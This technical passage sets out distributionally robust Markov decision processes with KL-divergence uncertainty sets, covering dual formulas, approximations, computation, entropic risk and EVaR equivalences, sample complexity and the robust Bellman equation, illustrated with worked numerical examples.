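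$$\frac{p_\lambda(x)}{p_\lambda(y)}=\frac{q(x)}{q(y)}\;e^{(V(y)-V(x))/\lambda}.$$

In the example, the odds of failure against success rise by a factor of about 3.1, from 1:9 to about 1:2.9. At the same temperature, the odds of an outcome worth 5 against success would rise by a factor of only about 1.8. The worst case therefore changes the probabilities of middling outcomes as well as the worst one. Hu and Hong observe that when the nominal distribution has a density, the worst case also has one, on the same support. In many other robust optimisation problems, the worst case puts all its probability on a few points.

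The temperature $\lambda$ has the same units as value. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and leaves the worst-case distribution unchanged. Adding a constant to every value changes neither $\lambda$ nor the distribution. The temperature is also the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the radius $\delta$ grows. At $\lambda\approx8.8$, increasing $\delta$ from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the worst-case value by about 0.09.

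Each state and action has its own temperature $\lambda$, because the values of the possible next states are more spread out for some states and actions than for others. The planner must also recompute $\lambda$ whenever the estimated values change. Some methods avoid this by fixing one $\lambda$ in advance, which changes the objective by replacing the limit on divergence with a penalty.

### Small radii: the loss depends on the standard deviation

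For a small radius, a simple formula approximates the worst case. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, expanded it in powers of $\sqrt\delta$. For a minimum, the expansion is

$$\min_{D(p\|q)\le\delta}\mathbb E_p[V]=\mathbb E_q[V]-\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_q(V)}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\,\mathrm{Var}_q(V)}\,\delta+O(\delta^{3/2}),$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average of $(V-\mathbb E_q[V])^3$, which measures skewness.

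The square root appears because, when $1/\lambda$ is small, the loss from tilting is proportional to $1/\lambda$ while the divergence is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$. Tilting lowers the average by about $\mathrm{Var}_q(V)/\lambda$ and creates a divergence of about $\mathrm{Var}_q(V)/(2\lambda^2)$. Setting the divergence equal to $\delta$ gives $\lambda\approx\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_q(V)/(2\delta)}$ and a loss of about $\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_q(V)}$. Even a small radius therefore causes a fairly large loss, and halving the loss requires cutting the radius to a quarter.

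In the example, the variance is $100\times0.1\times0.9=9$. The estimated loss is $\sqrt{2\times0.1\times9}\approx1.34$, which gives a worst-case value of 7.66 instead of the correct 7.43. The approximation is too optimistic because the bad outcome is rare, which gives the distribution a long lower tail ($\kappa_3=-72$). Including the skewness term lowers the estimate to 7.39, which is closer but slightly too pessimistic.

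The simple formula can also give a value that is too low. Suppose success is the rare outcome, with a probability of 0.1, so the nominal average is 1. The variance is still 9, and the formula gives $-0.34$, although no outcome is worth less than 0. The true worst case at $\delta=0.1$ is about 0.01.

The formula is exact at every radius if $V$ has a Gaussian distribution, for instance when the next state is Gaussian and the value function is linear. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the optimal temperature in this case as the standard deviation of $V$ divided by $\sqrt{2\delta}$. Hu and Hong show that the worst-case distribution is also Gaussian, with a shifted mean and the same covariance.

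By the same expansion, the chi-square radius from the previous section, $\chi^2/(2N)$, puts the worst-case value below the estimated average value by about $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the standard error of that average. At 95 percent confidence, the multiplier is 1.96 for two outcomes, 2.45 for three and 4.28 for eleven. It grows because the ball covers estimation errors in every direction, even though only errors that lower this particular average can hurt the planner.

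Lam developed the expansion for a harder problem, in which one unknown distribution generates a whole sequence of inputs, such as the service times of successive customers in a queue. The adversary has to use the same distribution at every step, which makes the problem non-convex, so the dual derived above no longer solves it. The expansion still holds, but with a different variance in the leading term.

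### Large radii: the adversary reaches the worst outcome

As the radius grows, the temperature falls and the tilt becomes more extreme. The next table compares the exact value with the square-root formula for the same example.

| Radius $\delta$ | Worst-case failure probability | Worst-case value | Square-root formula | Temperature $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.145 | 8.55 | 8.58 | 23.7 |
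| 0.1 | 0.257 | 7.43 | 7.66 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 5.05 | 6.00 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.689 | 3.11 | 4.76 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.951 | 0.49 | 3.00 | 1.9 |
| $\log 10\approx2.303$ | 1 | 0 | 2.56 | 0 |

The last radius, $\log(1/0.1)$, is the divergence of the distribution with all its mass on failure from the nominal row, so the worst-case value is 0 at that radius and above.

The dual gives the same result. The formula for $g$ divides by $\lambda$, so its value at $\lambda=0$ is taken as a limit. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) shows that this limit is the lowest value among the outcomes with positive nominal probability. Hu and Hong prove that the optimal temperature is zero exactly when $\delta\ge\log(1/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the nominal probability of the worst outcome, or the total nominal probability if several outcomes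 tie for worst.

The threshold for one row can therefore be much lower than $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the radius by which every ball in the model has stopped growing. When success is the rare outcome, failure has a nominal probability of 0.9, so the adversary can make failure certain once $\delta$ reaches $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$, even though the smallest probability in the row is still 0.1. Wang and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to learn a good policy follows a different rule once $\delta$ is past every row's threshold.

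When there are finitely many outcomes, the divergence of the tilted distribution levels off at $\log(1/\kappa)$ as the temperature falls. Kim and Sreenath write that it grows without limit, which is wrong in this case. No temperature matches a larger $\delta$, so a program should check whether $\delta \ge \log(1/\kappa)$ before searching for one and, if so, return the lowest value directly.

Below the threshold, taking the lowest value among the possible next states is too pessimistic. Kim and Sreenath consider this shortcut for a program that samples $m$ next states and gives them equal weight. Putting all the probability on the worst sample requires a divergence of $\log m$. For ten samples this is about 2.3, which is 23 times the amount permitted when $\delta=0.1$.

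### Computing the answer

The derivative of the dual function has a convenient form:

$$g'(\lambda)=D(p_\lambda\,\|\,q)-\delta.$$

The temperature is too low if the tilted distribution is outside the ball and too high if it is strictly inside. Bisection starts with an interval that contains the correct temperature, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that still contains it.

Iyengar gives the starting interval. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values. The optimal temperature is at most $\Delta/\delta$, because $g(\lambda)$ cannot exceed the highest value minus $\lambda\delta$, which is below the lowest value when $\lambda > \Delta/\delta$. In the example, the interval is from 0 to 100, and the first five midpoints are 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 9.375. After ten halvings, the interval is about 0.1 wide, and the dual value at its midpoint is within 0.0001 of the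 answer.

Each test computes a few sums over the $S$ possible next states, so its running time is proportional to $S$. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Nilim and El Ghaoui give a total time proportional to $S\log(v_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, where $v_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the values and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. In the example, Iyengar's more detailed bound guarantees an error of at most 0.001 after 17 halvings. An ordinary Bellman update needs only one such sum, so the robust update takes perhaps ten or twenty times as long for each state and action.

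Newton's method instead uses the slope of the divergence to choose the next temperature. It usually needs fewer steps, but a step can be far too large when the slope is close to zero. This happens when the tilted distribution puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, because the slope is proportional to the variance of $V$ under that distribution. Kim and Sreenath therefore limit the step size when the variance is small.

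Ho and colleagues solve the problem in reverse. Instead of finding the lowest average within a given divergence, they find the smallest divergence that brings the average down to a target $\beta$. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this is also a search for one number, $\alpha=1/\lambda$:

$$\max_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{-\alpha\beta-\log\sum_x q(x)\,e^{-\alpha V(x)}\Big\}.$$

In the example, lowering the average from 9 to 8 takes a divergence of 0.044. This version is useful when several actions share one divergence budget, because it gives the amount of divergence needed to make each action worse. The search for the optimal $\alpha$ starts with the interval from 0 to $\log(1/\min_x q(x))$ divided by the gap between the target and the lowest value, so the interval becomes very long as the target approaches the worst outcome. Ho and colleagues give an example in which the optimal $\alpha$ grows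 with $\log(1/\min_x q(x))$, so a better bound could not remove that factor.

### Why there is usually no exact answer

Neither the two-outcome equation nor the general problem has a closed-form solution. Ho and colleagues note that even a single robust Bellman update may produce an irrational number, which no numerical algorithm can compute exactly.

The example shows how this happens. Suppose its worst-case failure probability $p$ were a rational number. Exponentiating both sides of the equation for $p$ would give

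$$\Big(\frac{p}{0.1}\Big)^{p}\Big(\frac{1-p}{0.9}\Big)^{1-p}=e^{0.1}.$$

The left side would be a product of rational numbers raised to rational powers, and so a root of some polynomial with integer coefficients. But $e^{0.1}$ is not a root of any such polynomial, so the failure probability is irrational. The worst-case value $10(1-p)$ is therefore irrational too, even though every number in the problem is a simple decimal.

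This matters little in practice because bisection can make the error as small as the computer's arithmetic allows, and the dual gives a lower bound at every step. But a claim that a KL problem can be solved in a certain time has to specify an accuracy.

Iyengar also considers two simpler sets, for which a program can find the worst case by sorting the next states by value, without bisection. A chi-square ball of the same radius lies inside the KL ball, and its worst case in the example is 8.05. A total variation ball of radius $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ contains the KL ball, and its worst case is 6.76. (Iyengar's constant for this outer set applies to base-two logarithms.) The true value, 7.43, lies between these two figures, but they are far apart, and bisection takes so little computation that a planner seldom has reason to settle for these bounds.

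### Numerical trouble at low temperatures

Computing the dual formula as written can fail when $\lambda$ is small compared with the values. Suppose two next states are worth 1,000 and 1,010 and $\lambda = 1$. In standard double-precision arithmetic, both $e^{-1000}$ and $e^{-1010}$ round to zero, so the program takes the logarithm of zero, even though the correct answer is close to 1,000.

The remedy is to subtract the lowest value $m$ before taking exponentials and add it back afterwards:

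$$g(\lambda)=m-\lambda\log\mathbb E_q\big[e^{-(V-m)/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\delta.$$

The exponential for the worst outcome is now exactly 1, so the sum cannot round to zero unless that outcome's nominal probability does. Terms for outcomes with much higher values may still round to zero, but they contribute almost nothing to the sum.

Some numerical problems remain after subtracting the minimum. At a low temperature, a small change in the estimated values can move most of the probability from one next state to another. Kim and Sreenath warn that this makes gradients unstable when a neural network supplies the values. If a program estimates the row from samples, the dual also depends heavily on how often the worst outcomes happened to appear. At a very high temperature, the calculation multiplies a large number by the logarithm of a number close to 1, which loses precision. This happens mainly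 when the radius is tiny, and the square-root formula is then a good substitute.

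## Penalising deviation instead of limiting it: the link with risk aversion

A planner can fix one temperature $\lambda$ in advance, rather than search for a separate one at every state and action, and penalise the adversary by $\lambda$ per unit of divergence without limiting the total. The worst-case value then has a closed form, which is a standard measure of risk.

### From a limit to a price

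The adversary now solves

$$\min_p\ \big\{\,\mathbb E_p[V]+\lambda D(p\,\|\,q)\,\big\}=-\lambda\log\mathbb E_q\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big].$$

The dual formula rests on this equality, and the tilted distribution $p_\lambda$ attains the minimum. In the earlier example, where success is worth 10 and has probability 0.9 and failure is worth 0, a penalty coefficient of $\lambda=8.81$ gives the same worst case as the limit $\delta=0.1$, with an expected value of 7.43. The penalised value is 8.31 because it includes the penalty of 0.88.

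The right-hand side is the entropic risk measure. A risk-averse person who fully trusts the nominal probabilities and has utility $-e^{-x/\lambda}$ for an amount $x$ finds the gamble as good as a sure amount $c$ that satisfies $e^{-c/\lambda}=\mathbb E_q[e^{-V/\lambda}]$, so $c$ is the same 8.31. This person therefore puts the same value on the gamble as a risk-neutral person who doubts the model. Most papers write $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$, with a sign that varies between papers.

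When $\lambda$ is large, the entropic risk is roughly $\mathbb E_q[V]-\mathrm{Var}_q(V)/(2\lambda)$. The loss relative to the mean is therefore roughly proportional to the variance, whereas under a small hard limit it is roughly proportional to the standard deviation. Doubling every reward doubles the loss under a hard limit but roughly quadruples it under a penalty with fixed $\lambda$. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) lists this dependence on scale as a drawback of entropic risk.

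### Osogami's equivalence

The identity concerns one gamble, and a policy faces a sequence of them. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, extended it to MDPs with a finite horizon and no discounting. In terms of rewards, let $R$ be the total reward of a policy with nominal model $P$. Then

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-R/\lambda}\big]=\min_{Q}\ \mathbb E_Q\Big[R+\lambda\sum_t D\big(Q(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

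where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. Maximising the left side means maximising expected exponential utility in a known model. Maximising the right side means solving a robust MDP in which the adversary pays for divergence at every step. By "equivalent" Osogami means that the two problems have the same optimal action in every state, whatever the parameters. (His formulas give the penalty a weight equal to the risk parameter, when it should be the inverse, which is $\lambda$ here.)

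The proof applies the one-step identity repeatedly. It works because the entropic risk of a total equals the entropic risk of its conditional entropic risks, a property that *RASR* (2022) calls the tower property and that most common risk measures lack. The planner can therefore work backwards from the last step with

$$e^{-V_t(s)/\lambda}=\min_a\ e^{-r(s,a)/\lambda}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-V_{t+1}(s')/\lambda}.$$

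The sum on the right is an ordinary expectation, so this costs about as much as solving the nominal MDP.

Osogami also treats random rewards. If the adversary can also distort the reward distribution, under the same penalty, the equivalent risk-averse planner first replaces each random reward with its entropic risk and then takes the entropic risk of the total.

### What discounting changes

With a discount factor there are two natural criteria, and they disagree. The static one takes the entropic risk of the whole discounted return, $\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$. The recursive one applies entropic risk to the continuation value at each step:

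$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)-\gamma\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\Big\}.$$

The static and recursive problems both correspond to penalised robust problems, but with different penalties. In the static problem, the adversary's penalty is $\lambda$ per unit of divergence at every date, while the rewards it can damage shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ each step. Relative to the value at stake, the penalty per unit at step $t$ is therefore $\lambda/\gamma^{t+1}$. With $\gamma=0.9$, it is about ten times $\lambda$ after 22 steps, so the optimal policy becomes less risk-averse over time and depends on the date. In the recursive problem, the penalty shrinks at the same rate as the rewards, so one stationary policy is optimal.

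Suppose a payment of 10 or 0, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, arrives after two steps, and let $\lambda=5$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The static criterion gives a value of 6.40. The recursive criterion gives 6.26 if the owner learns the outcome after one step and 6.10 if the owner learns it only when the payment arrives, although the distribution of the return is the same. Without discounting, all three values would be equal.

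*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves a related result for an agent who is uncertain both about outcomes within a model and about the model itself. The two layers of uncertainty reduce to a single entropic criterion if and only if they have the same penalty parameter. Recursive discounting violates this condition because, in present-value terms, the penalty per unit of deviation is smaller at each later step.

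Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, regard the choice between static and recursive risk criteria as a modelling decision. A static criterion may let the agent enter a dangerous state as long as the risk of the whole trajectory is acceptable. A recursive criterion discourages such states at every step, which may be necessary in a safety-critical application but can also be too cautious.

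A third version uses the long-run average. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues, 2022) studies the growth rate of the expected exponential of total cost. This rate is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix after each row is multiplied by the exponential of its cost. The criterion also protects against models near the nominal one in KL divergence, but its values and policies differ from those of both discounted problems.

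### Robust control in economics

Economists arrived at the penalised objective by considering how to act on a model one distrusts. In 2001, Hansen and Sargent proposed that the decision maker should act as if an adversary could distort the model, subject to a penalty of $\theta$ per unit of relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. They called these "multiplier preferences", and $\theta$ plays the role of $\lambda$. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, show that the resulting Bellman equation is the same as that of a planner who has risk-sensitive preferences and fully trusts the baseline model. Their penalty is inside the discounted term, so their objective matches the recursive criterion.

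In this literature, "constraint preferences" limit divergence instead of penalising it, but the limit differs from the one in the earlier sections. The adversary has a single budget of divergence for the whole future, and an extra variable called continuation entropy records how much remains. In a robust MDP with KL balls, the adversary instead gets a fresh $\delta$ at every state and action. A constant $\theta$ can reproduce the single budget because that budget has a single Lagrange multiplier. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that the two kinds of preference are observationally equivalent but rank consumption plans differently. The $\theta$ that reproduces a given budget depends on the problem, so an agent with a fixed budget and one with a fixed $\theta$ can choose differently when the stakes change.

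The penalty and the hard limit both start from one reference model, and some economists think this gives false comfort. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites Levin and Williams, who objected in 2003 that policymakers face much more uncertainty than a neighbourhood of one model contains.

### Entropic value-at-risk: the hard limit as a risk measure

The hard limit also has a counterpart among risk measures. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) of $V$ is

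$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(V)=\sup_{\lambda>0}\big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_q[e^{-V/\lambda}]+\lambda\log\alpha\big\}=\min_{D(p\|q)\le-\log\alpha}\mathbb E_p[V].$$

This is the dual from the previous section with $\delta=-\log\alpha$. A radius $\delta$ of 0.1 corresponds to a level $\alpha$ of 0.905, and a radius of 2.3 to a level of 0.1.

The level can be compared with that of conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. In CVaR the adversary may multiply any probability by at most $1/\alpha$. The resulting distribution has a divergence of at most $\log(1/\alpha)$, so it lies in the KL ball, and EVaR is therefore never higher than CVaR. It can be much lower. In the example, at level 0.905, CVaR is 8.89 and EVaR is 7.43. A planner who reads the level as "the worst 90 percent of cases" will get a much more cautious policy than they expect.

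Grand-Clément shows that applying EVaR at every step gives exactly the robust MDP with a KL ball of radius $-\log\alpha$ around each row. Applying EVaR once to the total return (static EVaR) gives a different problem, in which the divergences along a trajectory must add up, on average, to no more than $-\log\alpha$. Ten steps with a radius of 0.1 each allow a total divergence of 1, which is the limit for static EVaR at level 0.37. Over an infinite horizon, the adversary in the static problem must eventually leave the model almost unchanged, while the adversary in the step-by-step problem can keep distorting it.

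Unlike entropic risk, EVaR scales with the rewards, but it lacks the tower property. *RASR* still optimises static EVaR by dynamic programming, because EVaR is defined as a search over $\lambda$, and each value of $\lambda$ gives an entropic-risk problem.

### Soft robust MDPs

Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, treat limiting deviation and penalising it in one framework. Their "soft robust MDP" adds to each reward a discounted penalty for the adversary's deviation. A penalty of zero inside a ball and infinity outside gives the ordinary robust MDP, and $\lambda$ times the KL divergence gives the recursive entropic criterion. They prove that whenever the penalty is the convex dual of a risk measure, the robust and risk-sensitive problems assign the same value to every stationary policy and have the same optimal value. Some optimal policy takes one fixed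 action in each state, and a stationary worst-case model attains the optimal value.

When a policy randomises, their definition of risk averages over the chosen actions outside the risk measure, whereas the older Markov risk measure treats the random action as part of the risk. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies. Gradient ascent on the policy can stop at a suboptimal point under the older definition, but under theirs every stationary point is a global optimum, provided that the worst-case model reaches every state.

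The policy gradient looks like the standard one, except that the states follow the worst-case model:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^{\pi,\widehat P}(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $V$ is averaged over starting states and $d^{\pi,\widehat P}(s)$ is the discounted share of time in state $s$ under the worst-case model $\widehat P$. If that share is always at least $1/M$, exact gradient ascent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in at most $16AM^4/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ steps, with $A$ the number of actions. But a learner usually has samples only from the nominal model, and Zhang and colleagues concede that estimating this gradient from them is very hard.

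For logged data they therefore use another method, robust fitted-Z iteration. The quantity to learn is

$$Z(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big],$$

from which $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-\gamma\lambda\log Z(s,a)$ follows. Since $Z$ is a plain expectation, ordinary least squares can fit it to observed transitions, and the logarithm comes afterwards. The algorithm starts with $Z=1$, computes $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ for each logged next state from its current estimate, refits $Z$, and repeats.

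With rewards between 0 and 1 and a function class $\mathcal F$ rich enough to represent the updates, the number of logged transitions needed is of order

$$\frac{C^2\lambda^2\,e^{2/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}\log|\mathcal F|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}.$$

The constant $C$ bounds how much more often a policy in a shifted environment might visit a state-action pair than that pair appears in the data. The factor $\lambda^2e^{2/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}$ is smallest when $\lambda$ equals the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.9$, it is about 740 at $\lambda=10$ and about 490 million at $\lambda=1$.

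Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the exponential was necessary or came from their proof. Mortensen and Talebi showed that it is necessary for a learner who can query a simulator at any state and action. They proved that some problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions need at least about $SA\lambda^2e^{1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, but their own algorithm's guarantee had twice that exponent. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, October 2026) closed the exponential gap with a sharper analysis of the same algorithm. The upper and lower bounds for estimating the optimal values still differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

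Let $m=e^{-1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}$, the smallest value that $e^{-V/\lambda}$ can take. An error in the estimated $Z$ becomes an error in $\log Z$ after division by $Z$, which may be as small as $m$. If the samples also had a variance near its maximum, the number of samples needed would be of order $1/m^2$. The improvement comes from the fact that the variance is at most $(1-Z)(Z-m)$, so it is small when $Z$ is small, and its ratio to $Z^2$ never exceeds $(1-m)^2/(4m)$. A factor of $1/m$ remains because, if nearly every next state has the highest value, a state worth 0 with a probability of only $m$ contributes as much to $Z$ as all the others together, and it takes about $1/m$ samples to see it once.

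### What a fixed price gives up

Fixing $\lambda$ removes the need to search for its value at each state and action, and leaves learners with one fewer quantity to estimate. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one for a hard limit, which also had to fit the dual variable as a function of state and action. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* finds that its penalised KL version takes less computation and needs one fewer assumption than its constrained version.

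In exchange, the planner no longer controls how far the adversary deviates from the nominal model. In the table, the nominal failure probability stays at 10 percent and only the difference in value between success and failure changes.

| Difference in value | Failure probability, $\lambda=8.81$ | Implied divergence | Failure probability, $\delta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 0.003 | 25.7% |
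| 10 | 25.7% | 0.10 | 25.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 2.30 | 25.7% |

With a fixed penalty coefficient $\lambda$, the adversary barely changes the transition probabilities where little is at stake and makes failure almost certain where much is at stake. This is reasonable for a planner who worries about a limited total amount of interference, since an opponent would concentrate it where it does the most harm. It makes little sense when the uncertainty set represents estimation error, because a hundred repair records are equally informative about the transition probabilities however much a repair is worth. Some neural methods let $\lambda$ vary with the state for this reason.

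The penalised value is also not a guaranteed return. Suppose the machine's owner doubts only the repair probabilities and uses the recursive criterion. Repair stays the preferred action until $\lambda$ falls to about $115. At that value, the adversary's failure probability is 55 percent, well above the 36 percent at which replacement starts to earn more. The owner keeps repairing because the penalty is added to the value of repair, although the owner never receives that money.

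If every row of the true model has a divergence of at most $\delta$ from the nominal one, the policy's expected return is guaranteed to be at least its penalised value minus a maximum penalty of $\lambda\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This bound holds for every $\delta$ at once, which helps a planner who cannot specify a radius. For any particular $\delta$, though, the bound is at most the best robust value for the uncertainty set of radius $\delta$, and it is usually lower because the same $\lambda$ applies in every state.

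The penalty and the constraint can be combined. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) points out that a KL penalty treats all errors of equal divergence alike, even when the modeller can rule some of them out. The paper therefore minimises the penalised objective over a restricted set of models. For the machine, this could mean penalising divergence while capping the repair-failure probability at 50 percent.

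## Combining one-step worst cases: when the whole problem can be solved and when it is intractable

The adversary's problem at a single step has a known solution, whether the planner limits divergence or penalises it. But a policy runs for many steps, and the values of the next states depend on the adversary's later choices. If the adversary can choose each row of probabilities independently, one equation determines all these choices together. If the rows constrain one another, that equation can give the wrong answer, and even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be computationally intractable.

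### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the adversary chooses the row for each state $s$ and action $a$ from its own set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, and may combine these choices in any way. Such an ambiguity set is (s,a)-rectangular. Separate KL balls around the rows of a nominal model are the standard example. The robust Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

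For KL balls, the dual formula replaces the inner minimum:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big[-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{q_{s,a}}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\delta\Big]\Big\}.$$

In the earlier versions of the machine example, only the repair row varied. If both uncertain rows have a radius of 0.1, the breakdown probability can rise to 25.7 percent and the repair-failure probability to 39.5 percent. The solution is about $630 for a running machine and $470 for a broken one, and the owner should repair.

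When only the repair row was in doubt, the same radius made replacement the better choice. Now a running machine is more likely to break again soon, so the owner gains less by paying $60 extra to be sure of having one. The planner therefore cannot judge one row's worst case in isolation.

### Why the solution is the robust value

Take two guesses at the values, $V$ and $W$, that differ by at most $d$ in every state. Their averages under any single row also differ by at most $d$. If $p$ is the worst row for $W$, then

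$$\min_{p'}\mathbb E_{p'}[V]\le\mathbb E_p[V]\le\mathbb E_p[W]+d=\min_{p'}\mathbb E_{p'}[W]+d,$$

and the same holds with $V$ and $W$ exchanged. Maximising over actions cannot widen the gap, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$. The right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation is therefore a $\gamma$-contraction, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting guess.

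Grand-Clément points out in his 2026 notes that the contraction holds for any compact set of models, rectangular or not, so the equation always has a unique solution. Rectangularity ensures that this solution is the robust value.

To see why, let $V$ be the solution. For each state and action, pick the row that gives $V$ its lowest average. Because the adversary may combine rows freely, these rows together form a model $P^*$ in the ambiguity set. Let $\pi^*$ take the maximising action in each state. Under $P^*$, $V$ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, so no policy earns more than $V$, even if it randomises or remembers the past. Against $\pi^*$, the adversary also faces an ordinary MDP, in which its actions are the rows and its reward is the planner's loss. $V$ solves that problem too, so no model in the set pushes the return of $\pi^*$ below $V$. Hence

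$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\max_\pi\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The planner loses nothing by announcing the policy first. The policy $\pi^*$ takes one fixed action per state and is optimal from every starting state. The argument does not require the sets of rows to be convex. But it does not show that $P^*$ is the worst model for every policy, and a different policy may well have a different worst case.

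Satia and Lave noticed in 1973 that this is a zero-sum stochastic game, a type of game Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The planner picks an action, the adversary sees it and picks a row of transition probabilities, and the next state is drawn from that row.

### Fixed and time-varying adversaries

Nilim and El Ghaoui considered a fixed adversary, which picks a transition model at the start and keeps it, and a time-varying adversary, which may pick new rows of the transition matrix at every step. The time-varying adversary can choose the same model at every step, so it does at least as much harm as the fixed one.

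For (s,a)-rectangular sets and an infinite discounted horizon, a time-varying adversary and a fixed one do equal harm. If the policy depends only on the current state, the time-varying adversary faces an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal strategy that makes the same choice at every visit to a state and so amounts to a fixed model. Over a finite horizon, the two worst-case values can differ, because the most harmful transition row may depend on how many steps remain.

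They can also differ when the rows of the transition matrix cannot vary independently. Suppose a business earns 1 per period in good times and nothing in bad times, and switches between the two with the same unknown probability in either direction. The nominal switching probability is 20 percent, and a KL radius of 0.1 allows any value from 4.6 to 39.5 percent. The business starts in good times, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$.

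| Adversary | Switching probability in good times | Switching probability in bad times | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal model) | 20% | 20% | 6.09 |
| Fixed, same probability in both states | 39.5% | 39.5% | 5.62 |
| Time-varying, sees the current state | 39.5% | 4.6% | 2.85 |

A fixed adversary can do little harm here, because the switching probability is the same in good and bad times, so the business is still in good times half of the time in the long run. The time-varying adversary raises the switching probability in good times and lowers it in bad times, which reduces the long-run share of good times to about a tenth.

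An adversary that chose the two probabilities separately and then kept them would achieve the same 2.85. Grand-Clément proves in general that if the adversary sees the current state and action before each choice, the planner's best worst-case value is the same as against a fixed adversary with the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains the original one. Letting the adversary change its choices therefore makes the Bellman equation valid for any compact set, but it may make the problem much more pessimistic than the modeller intended.

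An adversary that must choose a whole model before seeing the current state has to track a probability distribution over the states the system might be in. Its problem then resembles a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to solve than an ordinary MDP.

### Sharing a budget among the actions in one state

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem studied a weaker condition, s-rectangularity. The adversary still chooses independently in different states, but its choices for the actions within one state may constrain one another. For KL divergence, a natural version gives each state a single budget:

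$$\sum_a D\big(p_a\,\|\,q_{s,a}\big)\le\delta.$$

The adversary now has to divide its budget among actions, so the planner may do better by randomising. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{(p_a)\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_a(s')V(s')\Big].$$

Suppose a state offers two actions that share a budget of 0.1. Each action, like the one in the earlier example, has a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and otherwise yields 0. If the planner always takes the first action, the adversary uses the whole budget on it, and the expected value is 7.43, as before. If the planner chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the adversary does best to use 0.05 on each. Each action then yields 0 with a probability of 20.7 percent, and the expected value is 7.93.

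Randomising raises the worst-case value because the adversary sets both rows before the action is drawn. If it could see the action first, it would use the entire budget on that action's row and bring the value back down to 7.43.

The order of play still does not matter, but the proof now needs convexity because it exchanges a maximum over randomised actions with a minimum over rows. An example from Grand-Clément shows what happens without convexity. One of two actions always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other always leads to a bad state worth 0, but the planner does not know which. After each attempt the system returns to the start. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and has a robust value of 2.37. If the planner instead tosses a coin only on the first attempt and uses the outcome to choose the good action from then on, the value is 4.29.

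The ambiguity set in this example contains only two models. If the adversary can also choose mixtures of them, it can make each action succeed half the time, so there is nothing to learn and memory does not help. KL balls and shared KL budgets are convex, so an s-rectangular KL problem always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

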